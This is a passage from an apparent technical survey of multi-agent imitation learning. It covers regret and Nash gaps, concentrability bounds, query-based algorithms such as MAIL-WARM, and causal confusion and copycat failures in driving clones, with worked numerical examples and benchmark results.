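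This term can be as large as the game allows even when the imitation is perfect. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players share all rewards and can each choose $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$. At the start, the expert recommends $a_1$ to both, which takes them down a path with no reward. If player 1 chooses $a_2$ instead, they reach a junction that appears in no recording. From there, a second path gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the players enter it if player 1 chooses $a_2$ and player 2 chooses $a_1$. The expert would recommend $a_3$ to both at the junction, so neither player could enter the second path by disobeying alone. The learned mediator has no recording of the junction to imitate and happens to recommend $a_1$ to both, so player 1 can disobey twice and collect a total reward of $H-2$.

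As long as both players obey, the two mediators produce the same situations and actions with the same frequencies, so the value gap is zero under any reward function. The regret, however, is 0 for the expert and $H-2$ for the copy.

The deviation in this example makes both players better off, so a large regret gap is not always harmful in itself. It does mean that participants have a reason to ignore the advice. That is a serious defect in a navigation service, but it may not matter to the designer of a single clone.

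### From a mediator to a single clone

The mediator's learned policy controls every participant except the one who deviates. With one clone and one partner, the clone follows the learned policy and the partner is free to deviate. The partner receives no recommendations, so a deviation here means any departure from the recorded partner's behaviour.

The two settings also differ in whose reward counts. Regret measures what the deviating partner gains, while the clone's designer usually wants to know what the clone loses. The partner's gain equals the clone's loss in a zero-sum game such as chess, but in the cooking game both cooks receive every reward, so a deviation that benefits the partner also benefits the clone.

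The junction lies between these cases, and the regret gap does not reflect its danger at all. A partner can only lose by failing to yield, whether the other driver is the clone or the demonstrator. The clone and the demonstrator therefore both have zero regret, so the regret gap is zero, even though the clone loses 1 in each encounter with a careless partner.

An agent with a zero regret gap can also fail with a partner who follows a different convention. In the corridor, a perfect copy of a right-keeping demonstrator gives its partner the same options as the demonstrator did, so its regret gap is zero, but it still collides with people who keep left.

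The regret gap is thus the right measure for partners who deviate because they benefit from it. For partners who deviate out of carelessness or habit, the clone's share in the equation above is more informative. Both measures depend on the demonstrator's unrecorded choices, so results about missing data for one usually apply to the other.

### Concentrability: how well the recordings match the new situations

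Some situations never appear in the recordings, but more often they do appear, only much less often than they will with a new partner. Suppose the recorded partner at the junction fails to yield once in 1,000 encounters, and the clone drives on in half of those cases because it hasn't learned to brake reliably. Its error rate on recorded encounters is only 0.0005. If the new partner fails to yield 200 times in 1,000 encounters, the error rate rises 200-fold, to 0.1. With a penalty of 10 per crash, the clone again loses an average of 1 per encounter.

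The factor of 200 is a ratio of visit frequencies. Freihaut and colleagues use the largest such ratio to bound how much a clone can lose. They assume a zero-sum game in which the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium $(\mu_E,\nu_E)$, and they clone both players. The Nash gap is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses against the learned policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

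$$\text{Nash gap}\;\le\; C\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,A\,\log^2(2|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{N}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded episodes, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of possible situations and $A$ the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. Episodes end at random, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is their average length, which plays the role of $H$. The factor $C$ is the concentrability coefficient,

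$$C=\max_{\nu\in \mathrm{br}(\hat\mu)}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\mu_E,\nu}(s)}{d^{\mu_E,\nu_E}(s)}\;+\;\max_{\mu\in \mathrm{br}(\hat\nu)}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\mu,\nu_E}(s)}{d^{\mu_E,\nu_E}(s)},$$

where $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs when $\mu$ plays $\nu$, and $\mathrm{br}(\hat\mu)$ is the set of best responses to the clone. Each fraction compares how often a situation would arise if the demonstrator met the clone's worst opponent with how often it arose in the recordings.

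The proof shows why a ratio meant to describe the clone involves the demonstrator. Let $\nu^*$ be the clone's worst opponent. In a zero-sum equilibrium, $\nu_E$ is already the demonstrator's worst opponent, so the demonstrator would score at least as well against $\nu^*$ as in the recordings. The clone's shortfall is therefore at most the difference between its score and the demonstrator's when both face $\nu^*$. That difference can only come from situations where the two would act differently. Calculating it requires knowing how often the demonstrator would reach those situations against $\nu^*$, but the recordings only show how often it reached them against $\nu_E$. The proof bounds the unknown frequencies by multiplying the recorded ones by the largest ratio of unknown to recorded frequency.

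If the worst opponent can reach a situation that the recordings never contain, the ratio's denominator is zero and the bound becomes useless. Freihaut and colleagues prove that a better analysis could not fix this in general. For every algorithm that learns from recordings alone, there is a zero-sum game in which the Nash gap stays at least as large as the average episode length, even with infinitely many recordings. This holds even if the algorithm also knows exactly how the players' actions change the situation. In the game of Tang and colleagues, that knowledge would help because the learned policies could use it to steer back to the recorded path. In Freihaut and colleagues' game, every combination of actions at the unrecorded situation leads to a different place, and a learner that knows where each one leads still cannot tell which one to prefer.

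These theorems concern the worst game for each algorithm, so they do not imply that cloning fails in every game with unrecorded situations. One could hope that it fails only in oddly structured games, and in particular that it is safe if the recordings cover every situation a sensible opponent would bring about against the demonstrator.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-state game in which a partner can exploit a clone that matches the recordings. Player 2 moves first and chooses between a harmless state, worth nothing to either side, and a contest that is worth 1 to player 1 when both play it well. Player 2 would lose the contest on average against the demonstrator, and so always chooses the harmless state. The recordings therefore never show the contest, and a clone of player 1 has no data on how to play it. Player 2 can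 then exploit the clone by entering the contest, which works only because the clone never learned the demonstrator's reply. For any algorithm that uses recordings alone, some game of this kind leaves an expected Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$.

The relevant coefficient is therefore larger than it first appeared, because it has to cover the best responses to any policy the learner might end up with. Freihaut and colleagues call it $C_{\max}$. Let $\tau$ be the Nash gap that an engineer is willing to accept. They prove that any method restricted to recordings needs at least about $C_{\max}/\tau^2$ of them in the worst case, while behavioural cloning needs at most about $C_{\max}^2/\tau^2$, multiplied by factors for the size of the game. No method that uses only recordings can improve on the $1/\tau^2$ dependence, so replacing cloning with a more sophisticated algorithm would not solve the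 problem.

Rare examples can still be enough when the demonstrator is consistent. At the junction, one recording of the demonstrator braking would teach the counting clone what to do. If the recorded partner fails to yield once in 1,000 encounters, the chance that the data contain no such example is 37% after 1,000 recordings and below 1% after 5,000. If the recorded partner never fails to yield, the chance stays at 100% regardless of the number of recordings.

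### When recordings are enough

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, looked for conditions under which a perfect imitation of equilibrium play is itself an equilibrium. It is if the demonstrators visit every situation with nonzero probability and the learned policies reproduce the frequency of every combination of situation and actions, because the learned policies are then identical to the demonstrators' everywhere.

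Neither full coverage nor matching actions is enough alone. The game of Tang and colleagues shows what can happen without full coverage. Bergerault and colleagues show that coverage is not enough without matching actions. They constructed a cooperative game in which the demonstrators visit three situations equally often and earn 2/3 per step on average. Another pair of policies visits the same situations equally often but earns −1 per step, because the players get there by different actions.

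Full coverage can also be of little use if the demonstrators visit some situations too rarely. Tang and colleagues show that if the demonstrators visit every situation with frequency at least $\beta$, a clone's regret gap is at most a constant times $\varepsilon uH/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on recorded situations and $u$ is the recoverability constant. They also give a game in which the gap is that large. In long interactions, $\beta$ can be tiny. For example, if every step offers two equally likely continuations that never meet again, each situation at step 20 has a probability of about one in a million.

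Practice in the environment does not remove the factor $1/\beta$. In single-agent problems, a learner can avoid compounding errors by acting, observing the results and adjusting until its behaviour resembles the recordings. Tang and colleagues show that in multi-agent problems this procedure has the same worst-case regret gap as cloning, up to a constant. The learner finds out where its actions lead, but it still doesn't find out what the demonstrator would do after a partner deviates.

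A more hopeful result concerns dominant strategies. A policy is dominant if no other policy does better, whatever the other participants do. If all $n$ demonstrators have dominant policies, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Nash gap}\le \frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_{BC}$ is the average difference between the action probabilities of a clone and its demonstrator in recorded situations, taken for the worst-copied participant. Concentrability drops out because the demonstrator's own policy is already a best response to the clones. There is no need to ask which unfamiliar situations some other best response might lead to.

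In long episodes, the bound is useful only if the error is very small. With two participants, an average length of 100 steps and an error of $\varepsilon_{BC}=0.001$, it guarantees only that the Nash gap is at most 40, out of a possible 200. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, the error would have to fall to 0.000025.

A more basic limitation is that few interactions have dominant strategies. Interactions that depend on a convention have none. In the corridor, for example, the better side depends on which side the other walker takes.

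The junction has dominant strategies. Yielding never lowers the partner's payoff, and the demonstrator's rule of braking only when necessary is the best reply to every partner. A perfect clone has $\varepsilon_{BC}=0$ and a Nash gap of zero, but it still loses 1 per encounter with a partner who forgets to yield. Dominance means that self-interested partners have no reason to deviate, but they can still make mistakes.

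Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to other games by adding a term $\delta(\varepsilon_{BC})$ to the numerator. This term measures how much a participant's best response can change when the others' policies change slightly. It is 0 under dominance and reaches its maximum of 2 when the best response changes completely. They construct games with full coverage in which even a tiny copying error changes the best response completely, because the error occurs in a rarely visited situation where a lot is at stake. They also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. In general, an engineer cannot tell from a low imitation error how exploitable a clone is, and there is no easy formula for converting one into the other.

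### Learning from similar situations

All these results are worst for clones that treat each situation as unrelated to the others. A clone that sees the speed and distance of the approaching car might do better at the junction. If the demonstrator once braked for a lorry that rolled back into the road, the clone could learn from that example to brake for a car that fails to yield.

Viano and colleagues study this kind of generalisation in linear Markov games, where a list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each situation and action. The expected rewards and the probabilities of the next situation depend linearly on these features. The concentrability coefficient then compares features instead of individual situations. It is large only if a deviation leads to a combination of features that the recordings hardly contain, so it can be small even when the deviation leads to situations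 that nobody has recorded.

Useful features have to group situations that call for the same response and separate those that do not. If all situations had the same features, the coefficient would take its lowest value, 1, but the clone could not tell a yielding car from one that keeps going.

It is hard to tell in advance which features will do this. Viano and colleagues cloned equilibrium play in a race to a goal on a 3×3 grid, which has 72 possible pairs of positions. One clone treated every pair separately, and another used 80 features designed to express the players' relative positions. Both fitted the training data perfectly but could still be exploited. A third clone, which used features from a linear neural network, fitted the data equally well and reached a Nash gap of zero.

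### What extra information buys

At the junction, it would be enough to ask the demonstrator what they would do if the other car did not stop. In larger games, the difficulty is knowing which situations to ask about. The methods below differ mainly in how they search for situations that a deviating partner could create.

MALICE, by Tang and colleagues, reweights the existing recordings instead of querying the expert, and requires that the recordings cover every situation. The algorithm runs the current policy against each possible deviation and counts how often each situation occurs. It then weights each recorded example by the ratio of this new frequency to the recorded frequency, so an example from a situation that has become 200 times as common counts 200 times as much. The next policy minimises the weighted error under the worst deviation, and the process repeats. If the weighted error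 falls to $\varepsilon$, the regret gap is at most of order $\varepsilon uH$, without the factor $1/\beta$.

The weights cannot add examples, though. If the demonstrator brakes only twice in the recordings, those two examples receive enormous weight, and so does anything unusual about them. If the demonstrator never brakes, the weight is infinite and the method does not apply.

BLADES, from the same paper, queries an expert instead of relying on coverage. It works like DAgger, except that the current policy plays against every possible deviation before the expert answers. Its bound is also of order $\varepsilon uH$ and holds even if the original recordings have large gaps.

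Both methods are impractical as written because they try every deviation. On the grid with 72 positions and four moves at each, a partner has $4^{72}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{43}$. Freihaut and colleagues therefore designed two algorithms that search only for harmful deviations.

MAIL-BRO relies on a best-response oracle, a program that returns the best response to any given policy. In each round, the current clone plays against the oracle's best response to it. The algorithm samples a situation from their play, asks the expert for an action there, and shifts the clone's probabilities towards that action. The number of questions to the expert grows as $1/\tau^4$. The oracle is the weak point because finding a best response normally requires the reward function, which imitation was meant to do without.

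MURMAIL needs no oracle. It trains an opponent to seek out situations in which the clone $\mu_k$ and the expert $\mu_E$ disagree, whether or not the disagreement is costly. The opponent's reward is the squared difference between their action probabilities, which the algorithm can estimate from the expert's answers alone:

$$\sum_a\big(\mu_E(a)-\mu_k(a)\big)^2=\sum_a\mu_E(a)^2-2\sum_a\mu_E(a)\,\mu_k(a)+\sum_a\mu_k(a)^2 .$$

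The first sum on the right is the probability that the expert gives the same answer both times when asked twice in the same situation. The next is the average probability that the clone assigns to the expert's answer, and the last depends only on the clone. Training a new opponent in every round takes many questions, and their total number grows as $1/\tau^8$.

The follow-up paper by Freihaut and colleagues reduced this to $1/\tau^2$ with an algorithm called MAIL-WARM. It first trains exploring partners to reach each situation at each step while the expert plays the other side. It then records the expert's actions in these games and applies ordinary behavioural cloning to the recordings. The learning method is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of partners in the data.

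| Method | Needs, besides recordings or an expert | How it looks for new situations | Expert queries | Effect of halving $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICE | full coverage, practice in the environment | tries every deviation | none | – |
| BLADES | practice in the environment | tries every deviation | no total derived | – |
| MAIL-BRO | best-response oracle | plays the best response | $\propto 1/\tau^{4}$ | 16 times as many |
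| MURMAIL | practice in the environment | seeks disagreement | $\propto 1/\tau^{8}$ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | practice in the environment | reaches every situation it can | $\propto 1/\tau^{2}$ | 4 times as many |

The exponents leave out large factors for the horizon $H$ and the number of situations, so they do not show how many queries a particular application needs. In MAIL-WARM's bound, for instance, the number of queries grows with $H^7$ and with the cube of the number of situations. Viano and colleagues made the bound depend on the number of features instead of the number of situations, which matters in games with too many situations to list.

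In Freihaut and colleagues' experiments on the 3×3 grid, adding recordings did not change the Nash gap of plain clones. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. But their earlier experiments showed that cloning can be more efficient than MURMAIL when the recordings already cover the important situations.

Random exploration is sometimes enough to expose a clone's weaknesses. On a 5×5 grid, Viano and colleagues found that an exploring partner who moved at random did slightly better than one trained to find unfamiliar situations. Random moves did badly in a second game, where the clone's weakness appeared only after one particular sequence of choices that a random partner would make about once in 128 attempts. The trained explorer found that sequence, and the resulting clone was no longer exploitable.

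### Do ordinary partners expose these gaps?

One could object that people rarely behave as these theorems assume, since few partners work out a best response to a clone and few demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium.

The assumption about partners matters less than it seems to, because the careless driver at the junction is not trying to exploit anyone and the clone still loses 1 per encounter. Viano and colleagues found similar evidence in Connect4, a board game in which the first player can always force a win. They trained a plain clone and a clone with expert queries to play first, using a perfect solver as the expert. The opponents were an approximate best responder and five versions of the solver with different amounts of noise in their play.

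Perfect play would have won every game. The plain clone won none of its games against the best responder and between 0% and 54% against the noisy solvers. The clone trained with queries won 21% against the best responder and between 32% and 97% against the noisy solvers. The noisy solvers did not target the clone's weaknesses, yet the plain clone still failed to win almost half its games against the easiest of them.

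Unfamiliar positions probably don't fully explain the result. The plain clone also won no games against the strongest of the noisy solvers, whose moves should be closest to those in the training data, so its own copying errors may have contributed. In Connect4, a single wrong move can also lose a winning position. Road users and cooks can often repair a mistake, so an unfamiliar situation should do less harm in those settings.

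The worst case can greatly overstate the clone's loss with a particular group of partners. If a partner fails to yield in a fraction $p$ of encounters, the clone at the junction loses $5p$ per encounter. It therefore loses 5 with a partner who never yields, 1 with the partner in the example, and 0.005 with one who forgets once in 1,000 encounters. In larger games, an engineer who knows roughly how the new partners behave can likewise substitute them for the worst opponent in the concentrability ratio. The clone's loss relative to the demonstrator then depends on how often those partners create situations that are rare in the recordings. *Physical AI* similarly advises checking data coverage and distribution shift, among other things, before blaming supervised learning itself for a failure of imitation.

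People's mistakes can fill gaps in the data. If a recorded partner sometimes forgets to yield, for example, the recordings can show the demonstrator braking. In grid experiments by Freihaut and colleagues, recordings that mixed several equilibria covered more situations and produced a less exploitable clone, although its Nash gap still did not shrink with more data. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding deliberately suboptimal play to the demonstrations for a similar reason.

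The proof for equilibrium demonstrators relies on the fact that no opponent can push them below their recorded score, which is not guaranteed for human demonstrators. A driver who has only met courteous traffic may handle an aggressive driver badly, and a clone that copied the first driver's reactions in every possible situation would do just as badly.

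## Causal confusion: learning the wrong cue from driving records

The clone at the junction had no example of braking to copy. Other clones fail in situations that appear many times in their recordings, because they have learned to act on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. Researchers call this causal confusion.

### A light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) gave the standard example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Two models with the same network learn to imitate the same recordings of a human driver. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

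In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The graph for the human driver looks like this:

```
pedestrian a moment ago  ──→  pedestrian now  ──→  braking now
          │
          ↓
braking a moment ago     ──→  light now
```

The light is strongly correlated with the braking but does not cause it. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is usually still there, so a driver who was braking usually keeps braking.

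This mistake barely lowers a clone's accuracy in open loop. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute, for two seconds. Of the 600 decisions in that minute, 20 are to brake. A clone that brakes whenever the light is on misses the first of these, because the light is still off, and brakes one step too long at the end. It gets the other 598 right, an accuracy of 99.7%. A clone that brakes in response to the pedestrian but gets one step in a hundred wrong has a lower accuracy, 99%.

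In closed loop, the clone's own actions control the light. The clone brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the clone brakes, so it never brakes. If something else pressed the brake once, the clone would keep it pressed indefinitely.

Both of its open-loop errors occur when the driver changes what they are doing. These changes are rare, so the errors barely raise the per-step error rate. The problem shows up in $\rho$, the probability of at least one disagreement per episode, from the analysis of cloning over long episodes. For one-minute episodes like this one, $\rho$ is 100%.

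### Testing which cues are causes

De Haan and colleagues added a false cue to five simple tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. Some clones received the previous action as an extra input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the clones had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the held-back demonstrations better than the other clones but earned less reward.

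De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment that Dequan Wang and others ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that saw the car's past positions predicted held-back recordings better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99; lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though collision counts varied a lot.

Their remedy was to test different hypotheses about what the demonstrator was responding to. If $n$ variables describe the situation and each may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ candidate graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network for all of them by hiding a random subset of the variables at each training step and giving it an input that marked which ones were hidden. An engineer could then choose any graph and get a policy that used only the variables in it.

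To find the right graph, they either let candidate policies act and recorded the total reward, or asked an expert about situations where the candidates disagreed most. Trying every graph would take too long, so they fitted a simple model to the results,

$$\text{score}(G)\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i ,$$

where $G_i$ is 1 if the graph treats variable $i$ as a cause and 0 otherwise. Variables with a positive weight $w_i$ are probably causes.

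The search found the true causes for the hill-climbing car and the robot within tens of episodes when it used rewards. Expert queries also worked on these two tasks, and far fewer were needed than with DAgger, which took hundreds of queries for the car and tens of thousands for the robot to reach similar rewards. Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert predicted reward poorly.

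The method has not become a standard tool for driving. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) object in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. The linear model avoids most of that computation, but it assumes that each variable contributes separately, so it could miss two cues that are useful only together. The better-performing version also needs a reward, which imitation was meant to avoid. It has to let the wrong candidates drive, including those that ignore pedestrians, so in practice it needs a simulator.

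### Copying one's own past motion

A clone can make the same mistake without a dashboard light if its inputs include the car's recent motion. People rarely change their speed or steering much within a tenth of a second, so the recorded action is nearly always to carry on as before. A planner that learns to just continue its recent motion has the copycat problem.

A cloned car that has learned to carry on with what it is already doing often fails to set off again after stopping at a traffic light. Samsami and colleagues describe this as the inertia problem, which Codevilla and others identified in 2019. Samsami's team counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car was almost motionless for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. They also warn that reducing inertia can increase collisions, because a car that accelerates more readily hits other cars more often.

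Clones that copy their previous actions can also miss traffic lights, which fill only a few pixels of a camera image. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) compared how often three clones crossed junctions on green in dense simulated traffic. The clone trained with the paper's own method, designed to prevent copying, did so 66% of the time, compared with 31% and 42% for the other two.

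Engineers can withhold the inputs that a policy might copy. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that planners drove better in closed loop when they received only the car's current position than when they also received its past motion or its speed and acceleration. Its best planner received only the car's current state, and the researchers randomly hid parts of that state during training. Withholding a single signal may not be enough, though. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, the policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

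Information about the car's own motion can help or harm a planner, depending on how the planner is trained. *DriveMLP* compares planners with and without their car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. With replayed traffic, adding this information lowered a simple cloned network's score from 54.9 to 53.6 out of 100, and a cloned transformer network's from 61.3 to 54.8. When the simple network learned by reinforcement learning instead, the information raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning lets the planner experience the results of its actions. A car that never sets off falls behind the human's recorded path and loses reward.

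### A benchmark with new destinations

Copycat planners, which simply continue a car's past motion, are hard to detect with ordinary recordings because a car's motion over the next few seconds usually follows from its motion in the last second. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) therefore kept the start of each recording and changed the destination in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*.

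The researchers used 3,888 scenes of moving cars recorded by Waymo. Starting from the car's position after one second, a program searched the lane map for other places the car could go by driving straight, turning or changing lanes. It added 1 point to a route's score for each turn and 5 for each lane change, then discarded routes that scored more than 10, which ruled out most implausible ones. New destinations were as far away as the original, and the program dropped any that nearly coincided. This produced about 9,096 test cases, in which the same second of past motion can lead to several destinations.

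The imitation planner was MTR, a model that predicts six possible paths from one second of motion and a map. The joint method adds a second network, trained with reinforcement learning, that takes in MTR's internal features and the car's position, speed and destination. It is rewarded for progress and arrival, and penalized for jerky driving, leaving the road and getting too close to other vehicles. All the cars in the table below drove in closed loop among simulated cars that follow the IDM rule. The figures are percentages of test cases.

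| Planner | Destinations | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | recorded | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| MTR, most probable path | recorded and new | 20.6 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 61.3 |
| MTR, path nearest the destination | recorded and new | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | recorded and new | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
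| Joint method | recorded | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| Joint method | recorded and new | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

MTR was not told where to go, and the fall from 51.0% to 20.6% is roughly what one would expect if it reached the recorded destinations as often as before and almost none of the new ones. Zhou and colleagues recognise that this comparison is unfair, so they also let the planner follow whichever of its six paths ended nearest the destination. It then arrived in 30.8% of cases. This is better evidence of copying because it suggests that often none of the six paths led to the new destination. However, some of the failures may have other causes. For example, a car that was going too fast to turn in the recording may also be going too fast in the test.

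Zhou and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that the joint method improves adaptability, but not their conclusion that it improves safety. Arrivals rose from 30.8% to 49.6%, but the share of cars that crashed or left the road doubled, from 24.5% to 49.1%. Nearly all the cars that had previously done neither now did one or the other, and more of them crashed or left the road than arrived. The joint method also had the advantage of being trained with the destination as an input, so the benchmark does not show how much of the gain came from overcoming the copycat problem.

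### Cues from other road users

A clone that matched the demonstrator at every step could safely use any cue with the recorded partner, because it would keep creating the situations in which the cue works. Relying on the brake light does harm only because the clone is imperfect and its errors feed back into the cue, so this is a case of compounding errors. A cue that depends on the partner can fail with a new partner even if the clone is perfect.

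Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, and the demonstrator and a neighbour in the next lane both brake:

$$\text{neighbour brakes}\;\leftarrow\;\text{pedestrian}\;\rightarrow\;\text{demonstrator brakes}.$$

The neighbour's bright brake lights are easier to see than a pedestrian, who is small and sometimes partly hidden. Suppose the recorded neighbours brake for 98 pedestrians in 100, and a clone that looks for pedestrians notices 95. A clone that brakes whenever the neighbour does will then match the demonstrator more often and look like the better driver. With new neighbours who brake for only 60 in 100, the clone that relies on brake lights misses 40 pedestrians, while the clone that looks for pedestrians still misses 5.

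This example is only an illustration. If the recorded neighbours had braked for every pedestrian, no statistic computed from the recordings could distinguish the two cues. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress this general problem in *CADET*. Samsami and colleagues select cues by checking whether a variable's past helps to predict the car's speed. A neighbour's slightly earlier braking could also pass that check, unless the pedestrian is among the variables too.

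The nearest measurements come from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which tested how deleting road users from driving scenes affects models' predictions. Five people watched each Waymo driving scene and marked every road user that might influence the Waymo car. Between them, they marked an average of 13% of road users. The researchers deleted the rest and had several models predict the car's path again. The average distance between the true path and the closest of six predictions changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25–38% of its original value.

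In most scenes the prediction changed little, but in a few it shifted by more than a metre, and in one the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car had made. Deleting road users often improved the prediction, so their presence had not always helped. A nearly empty street is also unusual in the training data, which could disrupt the predictions even of a model that does not rely on any particular neighbour. Training on more data helped, as did randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training.

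Guo and colleagues removed one road user at a time from 81 recorded scenes and measured how far each removal moved the plan of SparseDrive, a published driving model. They judged relevance from geometry, mainly whether the road user was in the car's way or on course to hit it. Relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones on average. In a typical scene, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one. This compares the largest of about 40 values with an average, so it probably overstates the problem. When they hid the road users whose influence looked suspicious, the model's average distance from the human path changed only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, so an ordinary open-loop score would barely change.

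A neighbouring driver's behaviour may be informative even when that driver cannot physically affect the car. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes three cars swerving around a stalled car that a robot car cannot see. The robot car has good reason to swerve too. A driver who sees a neighbour stop at a crossing also has good reason to slow down, because the neighbour may see someone the driver cannot. A clone that ignored its neighbours would lose this information. A clone needs to treat a neighbour's braking as evidence of a pedestrian, without treating the absence of braking as proof that the road is clear.

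Some engineers train planners on altered scenes to discourage them from relying too much on one cue. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), the planner PLUTO learns to distinguish real scenes from copies in which the car ahead is missing or the traffic light has changed colour. Such alterations help only with cues the engineers have thought of.

### Recording where the driver looks

A driver's eyes give some indication of what the driver is responding to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze while they played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and drove in the CARLA simulator for 71 minutes. They turned the gaze points around each moment into a mask $g$, which is bright where the person was looking. The clone then minimises

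$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda\,\lVert m(o)-g\rVert^2 ,$$

up to a scaling factor. Here $m(o)$ is a map of the parts of the image $o$ to which the network responds most strongly, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gaze counts. The clone needs gaze data only during training.

In the ordinary games, the method improved on plain cloning by 13% on average. When the screen also displayed the previous action, as in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, it improved on cloning by 27%. It did not always repair the damage. In the game Q*bert, the displayed action cut the plain clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training brought it back to only 5,840. In driving, the gain over cloning was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on others. (The paper's headline figures of 179% and 76% compare its gain over cloning with the gains of rival methods, so they are not improvements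 in score.)

Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that their method does not address the copycat problem, because gaze shows where a person looks and the copycat problem concerns what happened earlier. Their analysis also assumes that drivers do not look at false cues, which is doubtful when the cue comes from another road user. A driver approaching a crossing may well look at both the pedestrian and a neighbouring car's brake lights, and the mask would then highlight both.

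### How the other cars behave in these tests

None of these studies isolates the effect of a partner who behaves differently. Roelofs et al. and Guo et al. scored predictions on recorded scenes, where nobody can react. Banayeeanzade et al. varied the routes, weather and lighting in their driving tests, but not the other drivers' style.

*DriveMLP* comes closest to addressing this question. It proposes that clones learn links between other cars' positions and the correct action, and that these links hold while those cars follow their recorded paths but fail once they react. In the nuPlan comparisons above, strong imitation planners did lose points when traffic switched from replay to IDM, but a plain clone's score fell from 53.6 to 32.4 on one test set and rose by two or three points on two others. The losses could also come from unfamiliar situations or from the odd behaviour of IDM cars.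 To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the pedestrian and the road the same and change only whether the neighbouring car brakes.

The cars in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues react, but not much like people. When all road users repeated their recorded movements, the human-driven car collided in 0.1% of scenes. When the other cars followed IDM, the same human driving led to collisions in 17.6% of scenes. MTR collided in only 12.2%, partly because it often made little progress, so its collision rate is weak evidence of how it would perform among human drivers.

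## Why recorded reactions do not predict reactions to the imitator

Many driving systems propose several paths, predict how the surrounding cars would respond to each, and take the best one, rather than copying a human path directly. The prediction models are trained on recordings of human traffic, and they can also introduce causal confusion.

In recordings, a driver who enters a roundabout boldly has usually seen that the car already in it is slowing. A model trained on these recordings learns that the other car tends to yield when a driver enters boldly. A planner that uses the model to judge its own bold entry will predict that the other car will yield, as if the entry caused it to slow down.

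### Observing a path and choosing one

Write $x$ for the agent's path over the next $H$ steps and $y$ for the partner's path. The recordings show

$$p(y\mid x),$$

which is how partners behaved when a driver took path $x$. The planner needs

$$p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x)),$$

which is how partners would behave if the agent took path $x$ whatever they were doing. The notation $\mathrm{do}(x)$ marks an intervention. Something sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about what would normally have caused it.

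Suppose the car in the roundabout starts to slow in 40% of encounters, perhaps because it is about to leave. Recorded drivers enter boldly in 90% of the encounters where they see it slow, and in 5% of the others. If someone enters boldly in front of a car that has not slowed, half of the drivers brake in time. Among recorded bold entries, the other car had already slowed in $0.36/0.39\approx 92\%$ of cases, so

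$$p(\text{yield}\mid\text{bold})\approx 0.92+0.08\times0.5=0.96,$$

$$p(\text{yield}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{bold}))=0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.70 .$$

A planner that relies on the first number expects trouble in 4% of its bold entries and gets it in 30%.

The general relation between the two quantities is short to derive. Suppose that at each step both drivers respond only to what has happened so far. The probability of the whole recording is then

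$$p(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y_{<t})\;p(y_t\mid x_{<t},y_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ means the path before step $t$. An intervention removes the factors for $x_t$, because the driver no longer chooses, and leaves $p(y\mid\mathrm{do}(x))=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x_{<t},y_{<t})$. Dividing the full product by $p(x)$ gives

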